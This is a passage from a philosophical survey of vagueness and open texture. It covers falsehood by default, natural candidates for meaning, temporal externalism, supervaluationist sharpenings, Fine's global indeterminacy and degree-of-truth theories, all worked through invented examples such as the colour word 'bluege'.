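Williamson breaks the tie over shade 5 by treating a meaningful statement as false unless something makes it true. He thinks people wrongly assume that a statement must be made false to be false, just as it must be made true to be true. Nothing makes it true that shade 5 is bluege, so on his view shade 5 is not bluege.

*Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names* (Weatherson 2003) describes how epistemicists could avoid the large burden of explaining how use makes some statements true. Those who believe in indeterminacy owe the same explanation. Once they provide one, an epistemicist can accept their account of the true statements and count all the others as false. John Burgess called this a parasitic strategy.

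On the island, the strategy gives a boundary but does not explain why anyone would be unable to find it. If only the two stipulations count, nothing makes any of the nine missing shades bluege, and the boundary comes just before shade 1. If similarity to the samples also counts, shades 1 to 4 may qualify, which would put the boundary just before shade 5. Either way, the islanders can work out where the boundary is once they know what counts. An epistemicist can reply that, for "bald", we do not know whether use is enough to make a particular man bald. On this view, our ignorance comes from the complexity of use, and the default matters only where use is not enough.

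Burgess tried to show that the default leads to a contradiction. Suppose a patch of colour is between red and orange, and nothing makes either "That patch is red" or "That patch is orange" true. The default then makes both sentences false, but Burgess thought an epistemicist must say that the patch is one or the other. Weatherson points out that an epistemicist is committed only to the patch's being red or not red, and there could be colours strictly between red and orange. The default also doesn't make both "red" and "not red" fail to apply. It covers only simple sentences, so "That patch is red" is false and its negation is true.

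A pair of words coined together raises a further problem. Suppose the islanders introduce "bluege" and "greenge" in a single ceremony, each with its own samples, and agree that every shade in the row is exactly one of the two. Neither word is defined as the negation of the other. Nothing makes either "shade 5 is bluege" or "shade 5 is greenge" true, so both are false by default, which contradicts the islanders' agreement. If they had introduced "bluege" first and defined "greenge" as "not bluege", shade 5 would be greenge, and if they had done the reverse, it would be bluege. Because they treated the two words equally, the default favours neither.

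An epistemicist could say that such a ceremony fails to give the words a meaning, or that real languages are never so symmetrical. The islanders might say one word more often, or say it first. But it is hard to believe that such facts decide the colour of a piece of cloth. The example applies to borderline cases as much as to unforeseen ones, since the islanders could have seen shade 5 all along and left it out.

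The problem also arises for ordinary names, without any invented ceremony. It is unclear where Mount Kilimanjaro ends, so many slightly different masses of rock could be the mountain. Dorr asks whether we could stand in exactly the same relation to two of these candidates, even though the name refers to just one. Weatherson develops this into an argument. Suppose the candidates have masses m₁ to mₙ. Nothing in our use of the name makes it true that Kilimanjaro has mass m₁ rather than one of the others, so by default this is false. The same goes for every other mass on the list, so Kilimanjaro has none of them. But an epistemicist holds that the mountain coincides with exactly one of the candidates and so must have one of their masses.

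Limiting the default to simple sentences does not help, because "Kilimanjaro has mass m₁" is a simple sentence. An epistemicist could use a different rule for names, but that rule would have to select a candidate, which the default cannot do. The argument concerns borderline cases, such as a boulder on the lower slopes, and does not require anything new to appear.

The letter i in mathematics has no borderline cases. It stands for a square root of −1, but there are two, i and −i. Dorr credits the philosopher Robert Brandom with using them as a test. In a preprint of *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy*, Hannes Leitgeb explains that exchanging i and −i throughout the complex numbers leaves their structure unchanged. For example, (2 + 3i)(2 − 3i) = 13, and this stays true after the exchange. If mathematicians care only about structure, nothing they say about i can make it refer to one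 root and not the other. Calling "i refers to this root" false of both roots would leave i without a reference. The example shows that use can fail to settle which candidate a term refers to even when the term isn't vague, but it doesn't show what happens when speakers meet a new object.

*Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy* (Leitgeb 2023) gives an example from mathematics. Mathematicians working with real numbers define the square root only for numbers that are zero or greater. If x is at least 0, then y is the square root of x exactly when y² = x and y is at least 0. This definition doesn't cover −4. On Williamson's approach, if the definition doesn't do enough to make it true that a number is the square root of −4, "it thereby does enough to make it false". That seems harmless for real numbers, but if we read the same definition as covering complex numbers, the same reasoning implies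 that no complex number is a square root of −4 either. Mathematicians nevertheless extended the notion, and they now say that −4 has the roots 2i and −2i.

An epistemicist can answer that the extension gave "square root" a new meaning. This preserves the default, but it requires treating a natural continuation of the old practice as a change of subject.

The default looks worse in the earlier example, where one woman provided the egg and another carried the pregnancy. Suppose past use was not enough to make "mother" true of either woman. By default, neither is the mother, and if nobody else is a candidate, the child has no mother. Hardly anyone would say that. So the default is not a reliable guide to unforeseen cases, even if it sometimes gives an acceptable answer in borderline ones.

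### Natural candidates for meaning

Perhaps a word's meaning depends on the world as well as on past use. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. Sider's *Writing the Book of the World* gives the standard comparison between "green" and "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Before that date, everything people have examined and called green is also grue. If natural properties are better candidates for meaning, "green" means green and not grue, even though past applications of the word fit both.

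Likeness to the things people have already applied a word to could settle many cases that nobody has met. The word "green" applies to an emerald still underground because it is like the emeralds people have seen, even if nobody has ever said anything about it. The same idea supports the view that chemists could find out whether Waismann's radiating metal is gold.

Naturalness helps much less with shade 5, because the property of being one of the shades up to shade 4 seems no more natural than the property of being one of the shades up to shade 5. Domosławski reports that Anna Mahtani and Ross Cameron have both connected sharp boundaries with natural properties. Williamson replies that we normally assume that no candidate for the boundary in a borderline case is more natural than the others. This reply is curious from an epistemicist, because it removes one thing that might have put the boundary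 in a particular place. But Williamson needs it, because his explanation of our ignorance requires boundaries that shift easily with use, and a strong natural boundary would not.

Even in science, there can be two natural candidates for what a word refers to. Leitgeb's preprint describes Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics. Modern physicists distinguish relativistic mass, which is a body's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, from proper mass, which leaves out the energy of motion. The two are almost equal for slow bodies. Each makes some of Newton's central claims true and others false, and Field thinks they are equally important in modern physics. He concludes that Newton's word did not refer determinately to either. Newton did not foresee the case of fast-moving particles, and the natural properties do not settle which mass his word referred to there.

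It is often doubtful that words such as "vehicle", "mother" and "polyhedron" have a single most natural candidate meaning. Naturalness can therefore settle some unforeseen cases, mainly for words that people use to pick out natural kinds, but it is a poor way to settle borderline ones.

### Letting later speakers decide

Mark Wilson described a community whose members had never seen an aeroplane. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* retells the story in a version adapted from Henry Jackman. Druids on an isolated island use the word "ave" for the birds there. They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. In one possible history, an aeroplane passes overhead and then lands. A Druid named Edwin calls it an ave, discovers that it is not alive and concludes that he was wrong to think all aves were alive. In another, he first finds the aeroplane wrecked on the ground,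 takes it for a kind of house and never thinks of calling it an ave.

In both histories, Edwin thinks he has always used "ave" with the same meaning, but the word turns out to cover flying things in one and only birds in the other. The two histories are identical until the day the aeroplane arrives, so the Druids' past use of the word is identical too. Counting their dispositions as part of past use does not settle whether an aeroplane is an ave, because they were already disposed to call it one if they met it in the air and not to if they met it on the ground.

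Jackman concludes that later use helps to fix what a word meant earlier, a view he calls temporal externalism. His main example is "gold" in 1650, when the standard tests, such as dissolving the metal in a mixture of acids called aqua regia, did not distinguish gold from platinum. By the time people found large deposits of platinum, chemists could tell the metals apart, and they decided that platinum was not gold. Jackman thinks that if people had found the deposits earlier, they would have treated platinum as a second kind of gold, just as people later counted both nephrite and jadeite as jade.

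Suppose someone in 1650 pointed to a platinum ring and said, "This ring is gold." We now regard the statement as false, but people in the alternative history would regard it as true. Jackman says that later use helps determine which claim the speaker made, and the metal in the ring makes that claim true or false. He calls a statement settled as true at a time if it is true in every history that could follow. In 1650, "gold is valuable" may have been settled in this way. The statement about the ring was not settled then, though given what happened later, it was false all along.

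Someone who agrees with Lewis can object that gold is a single chemical element and "gold or platinum" is a mixed category, so perhaps the word already meant gold in 1650 and people in the alternative history would have misunderstood their ancestors. The comparison with jade counts against this, since people let that word cover two minerals. The aeroplane is still a better example for Jackman, because "bird" and "flying thing" are both fairly simple categories and nothing about the world forces the Druids to choose either.

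Temporal externalism offers epistemicists an account of where boundaries come from. If someone coins "bink" for a shade of pink common on houses in Bermuda, she doesn't have to give it a sharp boundary then, because later speakers can supply one. This also explains why nobody knows where the boundary is in the meantime, since nothing has settled it yet. Williamson explains this ignorance very differently, because he holds that present use has already fixed a boundary.

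Later speakers may never supply the boundary that Jackman's view relies on. He admits that we have little reason to expect anyone to make "bald" precise, and that if the world ended tomorrow, no later use would make a statement about a borderline case true or false. He responds by turning the view into a claim about what speakers should do, which he calls normative epistemicism. He argues that by reasoning in classical logic, we commit ourselves to making our words determinate eventually, even if we have good practical reasons to put it off. But a commitment to set a boundary does not set one, so the view works better for unforeseen cases, which often force people to make a decision, than for borderline cases that people are content to leave alone.

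*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* argues against the view on other grounds. If Edwin has always understood "ave" in the same way, it claims, he must have had a stable belief about the word that already covered aeroplanes, and nobody can have such a belief in advance. A temporal externalist can reply that Edwin needs only a willingness to revise what he says. Jussi Haukioja takes this approach in *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019), where he argues that the view may hold for some natural kind words. People are often willing to accept correction without any idea of what the correction will be, which counts against the objection that this willingness must itself rest on such a belief.

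A simpler alternative is that the later decision changes the word's meaning. Matthew McGrath asked Soames what would happen if speakers extended a partially defined word to cases the definition had left out. Soames answered that the sentences would express different claims, which the speakers had never considered. On this view, Edwin is wrong to think that "ave" has always meant "flying thing". His sense that the meaning never changed is weak evidence against this view, because he would have the same sense if the word had ended up meaning "bird".

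The history of the word "computable" makes it hard to say whether later mathematicians discovered what the word had meant or gave it a new meaning. According to Shapiro, nobody in the early 1930s had settled what it takes to compute a function that has no value for some inputs. Today's definition allows a procedure to run forever when there is no value. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that the procedure should indicate in some way that there is no value. Shapiro thinks the earlier notion left the question open, and that today's definition proved fruitful. Following Waismann, he doubts that there is always a sharp answer to whether a word has kept its meaning over a long period. If he is right, it may be indeterminate whether the mathematicians made a discovery or changed the meaning.

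### Leaving a case unsettled

In Soames's story, calling shade 5 bluege breaks no rule, because the islanders made none for that shade. It would break a rule if they had seen all nine shades and decreed that the ones they in fact never saw belonged to a third category, neither bluege nor not bluege.

In *Comments on Soames' Understanding Truth*, Tappenden (2002) uses "smidget", Soames's earlier word for very short adults, to distinguish leaving a case unsettled from settling it as indeterminate. Speakers stipulate that everyone in group A is a smidget and that nobody in group B is, and they decide nothing about anyone else. Tappenden says the difference is that speakers can resolve an unsettled case later if they have a reason to. He compares this to US constitutional law, where a single body can introduce an expression and stipulate how people are to interpret it.

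Jackman imagines that the Supreme Court introduces the word "brownrate" to mean "with all deliberate speed", and deliberately leaves the definition loose so that it can add more detailed rules as new circumstances arise. If a school district then asks whether a two-year timetable is brownrate, the Court has not already ruled that the answer is indeterminate, or that it is no, as falsehood by default would suggest. Soames agrees with Tappenden that speakers often have practical reasons to leave cases open, and explains that they keep the discretion to adjust the word's meaning later. Contextualists develop this point further.

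The contrast applies to borderline cases whenever speakers could have made a ruling and did not. It matters even more for unforeseen cases, because nobody can make a specific ruling about something nobody has thought of. Speakers can still cover such cases with a general clause. Even without seeing shade 5, the islanders could have settled it as not bluege by adding "and nothing else is bluege", or as indeterminate by adding "and every other shade is in the third category". They added neither, and most speakers of natural languages never add such a clause to their words.

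## Supervaluationism: truth on every admissible sharpening

The islanders could still settle shade 5 by adding any of several rules to their word. According to supervaluationists, a statement that is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise is already true before anyone chooses one. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) is the classic statement of this view. It describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning that speakers can remedy by extending a word's meaning without changing it.

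### Ten ways to sharpen "bluege"

A sharpening of "bluege" makes the word fully precise, so that every shade either is bluege or is not. A sharpening is admissible if it fits what the word already means. Fine left admissibility undefined, but Roberts states three conditions in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*. An admissible sharpening includes every clear case, excludes every clear non-case, and never includes one thing while excluding another that clearly fits the word better.

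The clear cases alone would allow each of the nine shades to go either way, giving 2⁹ = 512 sharpenings. Most of these are absurd, such as those on which shade 5 is bluege but shade 3, which is bluer, is not. The condition about better fit removes 502 and leaves ten, numbered 0 to 9. On sharpening k, the k bluest of the nine shades are bluege and the others are not.

A statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible sharpening, and superfalse if it is false on every one. Fine identified truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity. Here is how some statements about the shades fare:

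| Statement | Sharpenings on which it is true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shade 5 is bluege | 5 to 9 | neither |
| Shade 5 is bluege or it is not | all ten | supertrue |
| If shade 5 is bluege, so is shade 3 | all ten | supertrue |
| If shade 3 is bluege, so is shade 5 | all except 3 and 4 | neither |
| Shade 5 is bluege and shade 3 is not | none | superfalse |

"Shade 1 is bluege" is true on nine of the ten sharpenings, but it is neither true nor false, because Fine requires a sentence to have the same truth value on all ten before it counts as true or false. Some philosophers instead use such counts to assign degrees of truth.

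The table includes statements that are supertrue even though their parts are unsettled. Fine called the logical ties behind them penumbral connections, after the penumbra, or grey area, of a vague word. His main example is a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, while "The blob is pink and small" is unsettled. Yet "pink", "red" and "small" are all unsettled when applied to the blob, so the status of an "and" sentence isn't determined by the status of its two halves alone. Sharpenings explain the difference, since some make the blob both pink and small but none makes it both pink and red.

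Penumbral connections also resolve the case of the islanders who coin "bluege" and "greenge" together and agree that every shade is exactly one of the two. Falsehood by default contradicted their agreement. On every admissible sharpening, the two words share a boundary, so it is supertrue that shade 5 is exactly one of the two, though which one is unsettled. The same reasoning applies to Soames's two pots of paint. Both are shade 5, so "Pot A is bluege or pot B is not bluege" is supertrue, and supervaluationists can keep excluded middle where Soames gave it up.

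List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, use an analogy with voting to examine why truth should require every sharpening to agree, and not just most of them. Each sharpening is like a ballot that marks every sentence true or false, and a theory of truth is a rule for combining the ballots. Majority rule can give inconsistent results. With the nine shades, "shade 3 is bluege" is true on seven of the ten sharpenings, and so is "shade 7 is not bluege", but both are true together on only four. Majority rule would therefore make each claim true but their conjunction false.

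List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only rule for deriving a sentence's status from the sharpenings that meets five conditions. The rule must work for any set of sharpenings, and whatever follows logically from true sentences must be true. If all the sharpenings assign the same truth values to every sentence, the rule must assign those values too. A sentence's status must depend only on its truth value on each sharpening, and every sharpening must be able to make a difference. If we also require every sentence to be true or false, no rule meets all the conditions. If we keep that requirement but no longer require that every sharpening can make a difference, the only rules left are those on which a single sharpening decides everything. They call this a dictatorship and identify it with epistemicism, since epistemicists believe that one sharpening is correct and the others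 are irrelevant. The proof shows what each side must accept, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that the status of "A or B" should come from the status of A and of B.

### A last shade that is no shade in particular

The sorites argument for "bluege" needs the premise that whenever a shade in the row is bluege, the next one is too. On each sharpening, some bluege shade is followed by one that is not bluege, so the premise is superfalse and "there is a last bluege shade" is supertrue. But no claim that a particular shade is the last is supertrue, because each candidate is the last on only one sharpening. For example, "shade 5 is the last bluege shade" is true only on sharpening 5.

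Fine suggested two reasons why the false premise tempts us. The first is that any stopping place seems arbitrary. The number of straws that breaks a camel's back seems arbitrary too, but nobody concludes that no number of straws would break it. The second is that the counterexample to the premise is a different shade on each sharpening, so nobody can point to one.

Many people find it hard to accept that an existence claim can be true when none of its instances is true. Jamie Tappenden called this complaint the objection from upper-case letters. *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi 2007) retells it with a critic who bangs the table and insists that if "either A or B" is true, then EITHER A OR B must be true.

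Fine answered with a comparison to ambiguity. Suppose John went to the river bank, and someone says, "John went to the bank or he did not." The sentence is true on both meanings of "bank", but neither half is. The comparison shows that this pattern makes sense, but it does less to show that "there is a last bluege shade" is acceptable, because people who reject that sentence don't usually think it is ambiguous.

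Rosanna Keefe, who defended supervaluationism in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), adds that a true sentence can still be misleading to assert. Weatherson (2003), in his *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"*, wanted her to discuss expressions such as "sort of nearby", which Michael Dummett and others considered ineradicably vague. If making such an expression precise would always destroy its meaning, it may have no admissible sharpenings.

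### Reasoning with "definitely"

On each sharpening, words behave as they do in classical logic, so every classical law is supertrue. Problems arise with rules for building new arguments out of old ones, such as conditional proof, which lets you conclude "if A, then B" when you can derive B from the assumption that A.

Suppose "definitely A" is true exactly when A is true on every admissible sharpening, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is supertrue whenever its premises are. The argument "Shade 5 is bluege, so shade 5 is definitely bluege" is then valid. Conditional proof gives "If shade 5 is bluege, it is definitely bluege." But on sharpening 7, shade 5 is bluege and not definitely bluege, so this conditional is not supertrue. Fine noticed this failure of conditional proof in 1975. Williamson (2018), in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*, shows that proof by contradiction,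 argument by cases and contraposition also fail.

Keefe replied that these rules fail only when "definitely" or a similar expression is present. Delia Graff Fara found an example without one:

- X is tall. Y is not tall. So X is more than a millimetre taller than Y.
- X is tall. X is no more than a millimetre taller than Y. So Y is tall.

The borderline region for "tall" is much wider than a millimetre, so if both premises of the upper argument are supertrue, its conclusion is true too. Contraposing the upper argument gives the lower one, which is a step in a sorites paradox and does not preserve supertruth.

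Williamson finds the same problem in mathematics, where the symbol ≈, for "approximately equal", is deliberately vague. Suppose x ≈ y means that x and y differ by less than some amount, which could be anything from 1 to 2. If "x ≈ y" and "y ≈ z" are both supertrue, each pair differs by less than 1, so x and z differ by less than 2. But "x and z are not approximately equal" is supertrue only if they differ by at least 2. The three statements can never be supertrue together, so they contradict each other by the supervaluationist's standard. No mathematician thinks they do, because nobody expects approximate equality to carry over from one pair to the next indefinitely.

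Keefe's remedy is to restrict the rules so that, when we have derived B from A, we may conclude only "if definitely A, then B". Weatherson objects that her rules are too weak to prove even "if p, then p". Williamson adds that people would have to keep track of which arguments were safe to use with the ordinary rules, and there is little sign that they do.

Varzi has a better reply, which is to change the definition of validity. He prefers local validity, on which an argument is valid if, on each sharpening taken separately, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. "Shade 5 is bluege, so it is definitely bluege" is then invalid, because it fails on sharpening 7. This definition keeps all the classical rules. We can still express the other kind of validity, global validity, by adding a supertruth operator to the premises and conclusion.

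Williamson objects that defining validity locally abandons the idea that truth is supertruth, since a valid argument should preserve truth. However, locally valid arguments with a single conclusion do preserve supertruth, because if the premises are true on every sharpening, so is the conclusion. The local definition only rules out some arguments that the global one allows. Varzi points out that we often reason from premises that may not be supertrue, as when someone unsure what "small" means says that if x is small and y is smaller than x, then y is small too.

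### Keeping bivalence

Even with local validity, supervaluationists who identify truth with supertruth must reject the principle that "p" is true if and only if p, which Williamson's argument for bivalence relies on. Roberts explains that they must reject it because they keep excluded middle. It is supertrue that shade 5 is bluege or not bluege, so the principle would make either "shade 5 is bluege" or "shade 5 is not bluege" true, but neither is supertrue.

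Fine held that "true" can mean either truth on a single sharpening, which satisfies the principle but leaves no gaps, or supertruth, which leaves gaps but does not satisfy the principle. Keefe says that we are attracted to the principle because "p" and "'p' is true" each follow from the other in the global sense. That explains the attraction but relies on the definition of validity that caused the trouble with conditional proof.

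Some later philosophers keep the sharpenings but reject the identification of truth with supertruth. *Classicism and Indeterminacy* (Williams 2011) describes a view on which exactly one sharpening is correct, and truth is truth on that one. Supertruth is only definite truth. Every statement is then true or false, the principle about truth holds, and logic is entirely classical. According to its supporters, this view differs from epistemicism because it is indeterminate which sharpening is correct. Williamson has long argued that the difference is empty. If one sharpening is correct and nobody can say which, "indeterminate" may simply mean "unknowable".

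Williams answers with an example about credence, or degree of belief. A bag contains one coloured patch, and you are 50% confident that it is a clear red and 50% confident that it is a particular borderline shade. An epistemicist who thinks the borderline shade is as likely as not to be red will set your credence that the patch is red at 0.5 plus half of 0.5, or 0.75. But the right credence is 1 on a sharpening that counts the borderline shade as red, because the patch is then certain to be red, and 0.5 on a sharpening that does not. No sharpening makes 0.75 right, so Williams concludes that it is definitely wrong. He draws similar conclusions about action.

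The two views differ, at least about what to believe, but it is less clear whether the difference favours Williams. On his view you should have a credence of 1 or 0.5, and it is indeterminate which, so you cannot set out to get it right. He says a neutral observer could not fault either choice. Someone who thinks 0.75 is a reasonable credence here has a reason to treat borderline cases as ordinary uncertainty.

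Iacona, in *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing*, keeps classical logic in another way. A cat is lying half on a mat and half on the floor, and a grandmother in another room guesses that it is on the mat. Her statement would be true if she were worried about a muddy cat on an expensive mat, but false if she were worried that the cat might get cold on the floor. What she has in mind does not decide between the two, so Iacona concludes that she has not said any one thing that could be true or false. Each precise interpretation of her words still obeys bivalence.

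### Why Fine changed his mind

Fine eventually gave up supervaluationism. In *The possibility of vagueness* (Fine 2015), he argues that philosophers, himself included, were wrong to explain vagueness by starting from single borderline cases. A row of stepping stones can be uneven although no stone is uneven on its own. Fine thinks a word is similarly vague in how it applies to a range of things. He calls this global indeterminacy, as opposed to the local indeterminacy of a single case.

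Fine mainly objects that supervaluationists cannot deny that there is a sharp line. If someone must answer yes or no to "Is it bluege?" for each of the nine shades, there are 512 possible sets of answers. A supervaluationist rejects the 502 that are out of order and accepts that one of the other ten is correct, since on every sharpening one of them is. But each of the ten draws a line between two neighbouring shades. Fine wants to reject all 512. He calls refusing to do so "extraordinary and quite counter-intuitive", and thinks that talk of what is definitely bluege only moves the sharp line somewhere else.

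In classical logic, nobody can consistently reject all 512, because one of them must be right. Fine therefore changes the logic. He expresses the indeterminacy of a series of claims p₁, p₂, …, pₙ as

not [(p₁ or not p₁) and (p₂ or not p₂) and … and (pₙ or not pₙ)].

In his logic this can be true when there are two or more claims, but it is a contradiction when there is only one. So one may not deny that shade 5 is bluege or not bluege, but one may deny that this holds for all nine shades together.

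Fine makes this possible with an unusual account of "not". He evaluates sentences at different possible uses of the language, some of which are compatible with each other. "Not A" is true at a use only if A is not true at any use compatible with it. In a review of Fine's 2020 book *Vagueness: A Global Approach*, Williamson gives a small model with two compatible uses, the first making a patch red and the second making it orange. "The patch is not red" is true at neither use, so "the patch is red or not red" is true only at the first. Likewise, "the patch is orange or not orange" is true only at the second. The two are never true together, so Fine can deny their conjunction. Williamson remarks that this looks very like an ordinary borderline case, with one object and two competing words.

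The new logic blocks the sorites paradox, but it also blocks some everyday inferences. *Global Indeterminacy* (2008), a report of a talk by Fine, notes that he gives up the inference from "A" and "not both A and not B" to "B". He can therefore accept that shade 4 is bluege, and that it is not the case that shade 4 is bluege while shade 5 is not, without having to conclude that shade 5 is bluege. In Williamson's example of a similar inference that fails, you are sure that Janet is going to a party, and someone trustworthy tells you that she and John are not both going. Fine's logic does not let you conclude that John is not going.

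Williamson also objects that Fine uses classical reasoning to prove results about his logic. Someone could use Fine's framework to define a simpler "not" and a "definitely" that would bring back the problems Fine wants to avoid. Fine denies that these definitions express real concepts. Williamson replies that, if they don't, the framework is a device for calculating which inferences are valid, and Fine cannot also use it to explain why natural inferences fail. Williamson calls the book cleverer and more creative than most work on vagueness, but doubts that it is a step towards the truth.

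Roy Sorensen's review of the same book defends local indeterminacy. Someone who sees a copy of one book between two copies of another can know that a copy is in the wrong place without knowing which. Similarly, there may be a borderline case somewhere in a series even if we cannot pick it out. Sorensen also looks for vagueness that needs only one object. He defines a thing as "lonely" if nothing wholly separate from it exists. A gardener's only carrot is a borderline case of "lonely" if it has a shoot so well developed that it is unclear whether there is one carrot or two. Fine could answer that this is a third kind of indeterminacy, since he need not claim that all indeterminacy is global or local.

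Unforeseen cases raise the same problem for Fine's account. The child with an egg mother and a birth mother fits it, because there are two women and Fine can deny that each of them either is or is not the mother. Waismann's radiating metal is harder to fit because it is one new substance that belongs to no series, and Fine's formula is a contradiction when applied to a single claim.

### Sharpening a word for a case nobody imagined

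Supervaluationists can easily say that "the radiating metal is gold" is true on some sharpenings and false on others. It is harder for them to say which sharpenings are admissible when a new case arises. In 1975, Fine compared open texture with the possibility of borderline cases. He wrote that "bald" would still be vague in a world where every man was either hairy or completely hairless, because borderline cases would still be possible.

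For the nine shades, the clear cases and the order of the colours settled which sharpenings were admissible. Fine says that we grasp the sharpenings of a word like "red" all at once, through a sliding scale, without thinking of each one. But no scale for "gold" includes radiation. It is not obvious whether a metal that radiates fits "gold" worse than one that does not, so the condition about better fit gives no guidance. And if "clear cases" means only cases that people have already met, a sharpening of "vehicle" that leaves out electric cars would have been admissible in 1800. "An electric car is a vehicle" would then not have been supertrue, although an electric car is a clear case of a vehicle. Supervaluationists therefore have to count at least some cases as clear because of how speakers were disposed to judge them, or because of real similarities with familiar examples, which brings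 back the question of how much past use can settle.

The known connections between words are no more reliable. Before anyone imagined the radiating metal, people accepted that whatever passes every chemical test for gold is gold. If every sharpening must preserve that connection, it is supertrue that the new metal is gold. If the connection was only a useful generalisation about the metals people knew, some sharpenings can violate it, and whether the new metal is gold is an open question. Past speakers had no reason to distinguish these two kinds of connection. Mathematicians faced the same choice over the picture frame, since Euler's formula could be part of what "polyhedron" meant or a discovery about the solids they knew.

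In the case of the two mothers, people had accepted that the woman who provides the egg is the mother, that the woman who gives birth is the mother, and that a child has only one mother. These claims cannot all be true when the two women are different, so every sharpening has to give up at least one. If every sharpening keeps the claim that the child has exactly one mother, that claim is supertrue, but it is unsettled which woman is the mother. This is much more plausible than saying that the child has no mother. But a community could also decide that both women are mothers, and if that is an admissible sharpening, "the child has exactly one mother" is not supertrue.

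Sometimes the alternatives are already in use. List and colleagues mention a 19th-century court case in New York about whether whale oil was fish oil, and so whether a man owed an inspector $75 for inspecting three casks of it. In everyday speech, sea creatures were fish, while scientists classified whales as mammals. Each side could cite an established use of the word, and the court chose the everyday one. The radiating metal is different because no established use of "gold" takes radiation into account. Varzi calls it notoriously difficult to say what makes a sharpening admissible, and Weatherson complains that Keefe says little about this beyond requiring sharpenings to respect penumbral connections. The answer matters little for shade 5, which is unsettled on any reasonable account of admissibility. For an unforeseen case, it can determine whether a statement is supertrue, superfalse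 or neither.

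## Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

Supervaluationists count shade 1 and shade 9 as equally unsettled, although shade 1 is much closer to being clearly bluege. Degree theorists mark the difference with a number from 0 to 1 that measures how true a sentence is. On their view, "shade 1 is bluege" is nearly true and "shade 9 is bluege" is nearly false.

Degrees of truth differ from degrees of belief. Suppose a degree theorist assigns 0.6 to "shade 4 is bluege". She means that the statement itself is true to degree 0.6. On her view, someone who sees the shade in perfect light can know this and has nothing further to discover about whether the shade is bluege. Now suppose a closed pot contains either a shade that the designers stipulated to be bluege or one that they stipulated not to be, and a painter is 60 per cent confident that it contains the first. Her 0.6 is a credence, or degree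 of belief. The paint is either fully bluege or not bluege at all, and she can find out which by lifting the lid.

Crosscombe and Lawry (2016), in *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*, illustrate the difference with a woman called Ethel. If you learn that she is borderline short, you learn roughly how tall she is, but if you learn that nobody knows whether she is short, you learn nothing about her height.

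### Two ways to calculate

The most common rules for combining degrees of truth come from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz and from fuzzy logic, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh founded in the 1960s:

- The degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A.
- The degree of "A and B" is the lower of the two degrees.
- The degree of "A or B" is the higher of the two.
- The degree of "if A, then B" is 1 minus the amount by which B's degree falls below A's, or 1 if it does not fall below.

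These rules offer a diagnosis of the sorites paradox. If the degree to which a shade is bluege falls by 0.1 at each step along the row, from 1 for the last shade stipulated to be bluege to 0 for the first one stipulated not to be, then each of the ten premises "if this shade is bluege, so is the next" is true to degree 0.9. People accept each premise because it is nearly true, but the small losses add up, and after ten steps the conclusion is true to degree 0.

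The other method is to count sharpenings. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, credits it to David Lewis and Hans Kamp's work in the 1970s. A statement's degree of truth is the proportion of admissible sharpenings on which it is true, so "shade 3 is bluege" gets 0.7 because it is true on sharpenings 3 to 9. For an "and" sentence, one counts the sharpenings on which both halves are true. The resulting numbers obey the laws of probability, although they do not measure anybody's uncertainty.

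Dorothy Edgington's "verities" behave the same way. She defines them as degrees of closeness to clear truth and, as Decock and Douven (2017) report, assumes that they have the form of probabilities. In her diagnosis of the sorites, the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of clear truth by as much as all its premises do combined. Ten premises with a verity of 0.9 each can therefore lead to a conclusion with a verity of 0.

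The two methods agree about each shade on its own and disagree about combinations:

| Statement | Minimum and maximum rules | Counting sharpenings |
|---|---|---|
| Shade 3 is bluege | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shade 5 is bluege | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shade 3 is bluege and shade 5 is not | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Shade 5 is bluege and shade 3 is not | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shade 5 is bluege or it is not | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shade 5 is bluege and it is not | 0.5 | 0 |

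Shade 3 is bluer than shade 5, so nobody could sensibly call shade 5 bluege and deny that shade 3 is. Counting gives that combination 0, as it should. The minimum rule gives it 0.3, because the rule uses only the numbers 0.5 and 0.3 and so leaves out the penumbral connection between two shades in the same row.

A more sophisticated formula for "and" would not help. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* adapts an example from Keefe in which Tek is tall to degree 0.5 and Tim, who is shorter, is tall to degree 0.4. "Tek is not tall" also has degree 0.5, so any rule that uses only the degrees of the two halves must give "Tim is tall and Tek is tall" the same degree as "Tim is tall and Tek is not", even though the first is a reasonable thing to say about two tallish men and the second is absurd.

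Counting also has a drawback, since it makes "there is a last bluege shade" true to degree 1, while the minimum and maximum rules give that sentence only 0.5. MacFarlane sees a similar advantage in degree theories. In classical logic, if a person with 50 million dollars is rich and a person with one dollar is not, a single dollar somewhere makes the difference. A degree theorist can block the proof, because deriving a contradiction from a statement shows only that it is not fully true, and it may still be half true. Each method therefore gets something right that the other gets wrong, and someone who finds a sharp last shade incredible has a reason to accept the minimum and maximum rules despite the 0.3.

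Philosophers also disagree about whether counting yields degrees of *truth*. Keefe, as a supervaluationist, accepts the counts only as a useful device. Edgington suggested that her semantics and classical semantics describe the same phenomenon and don't compete, but *Verities and truth-values* argues that classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two are related.

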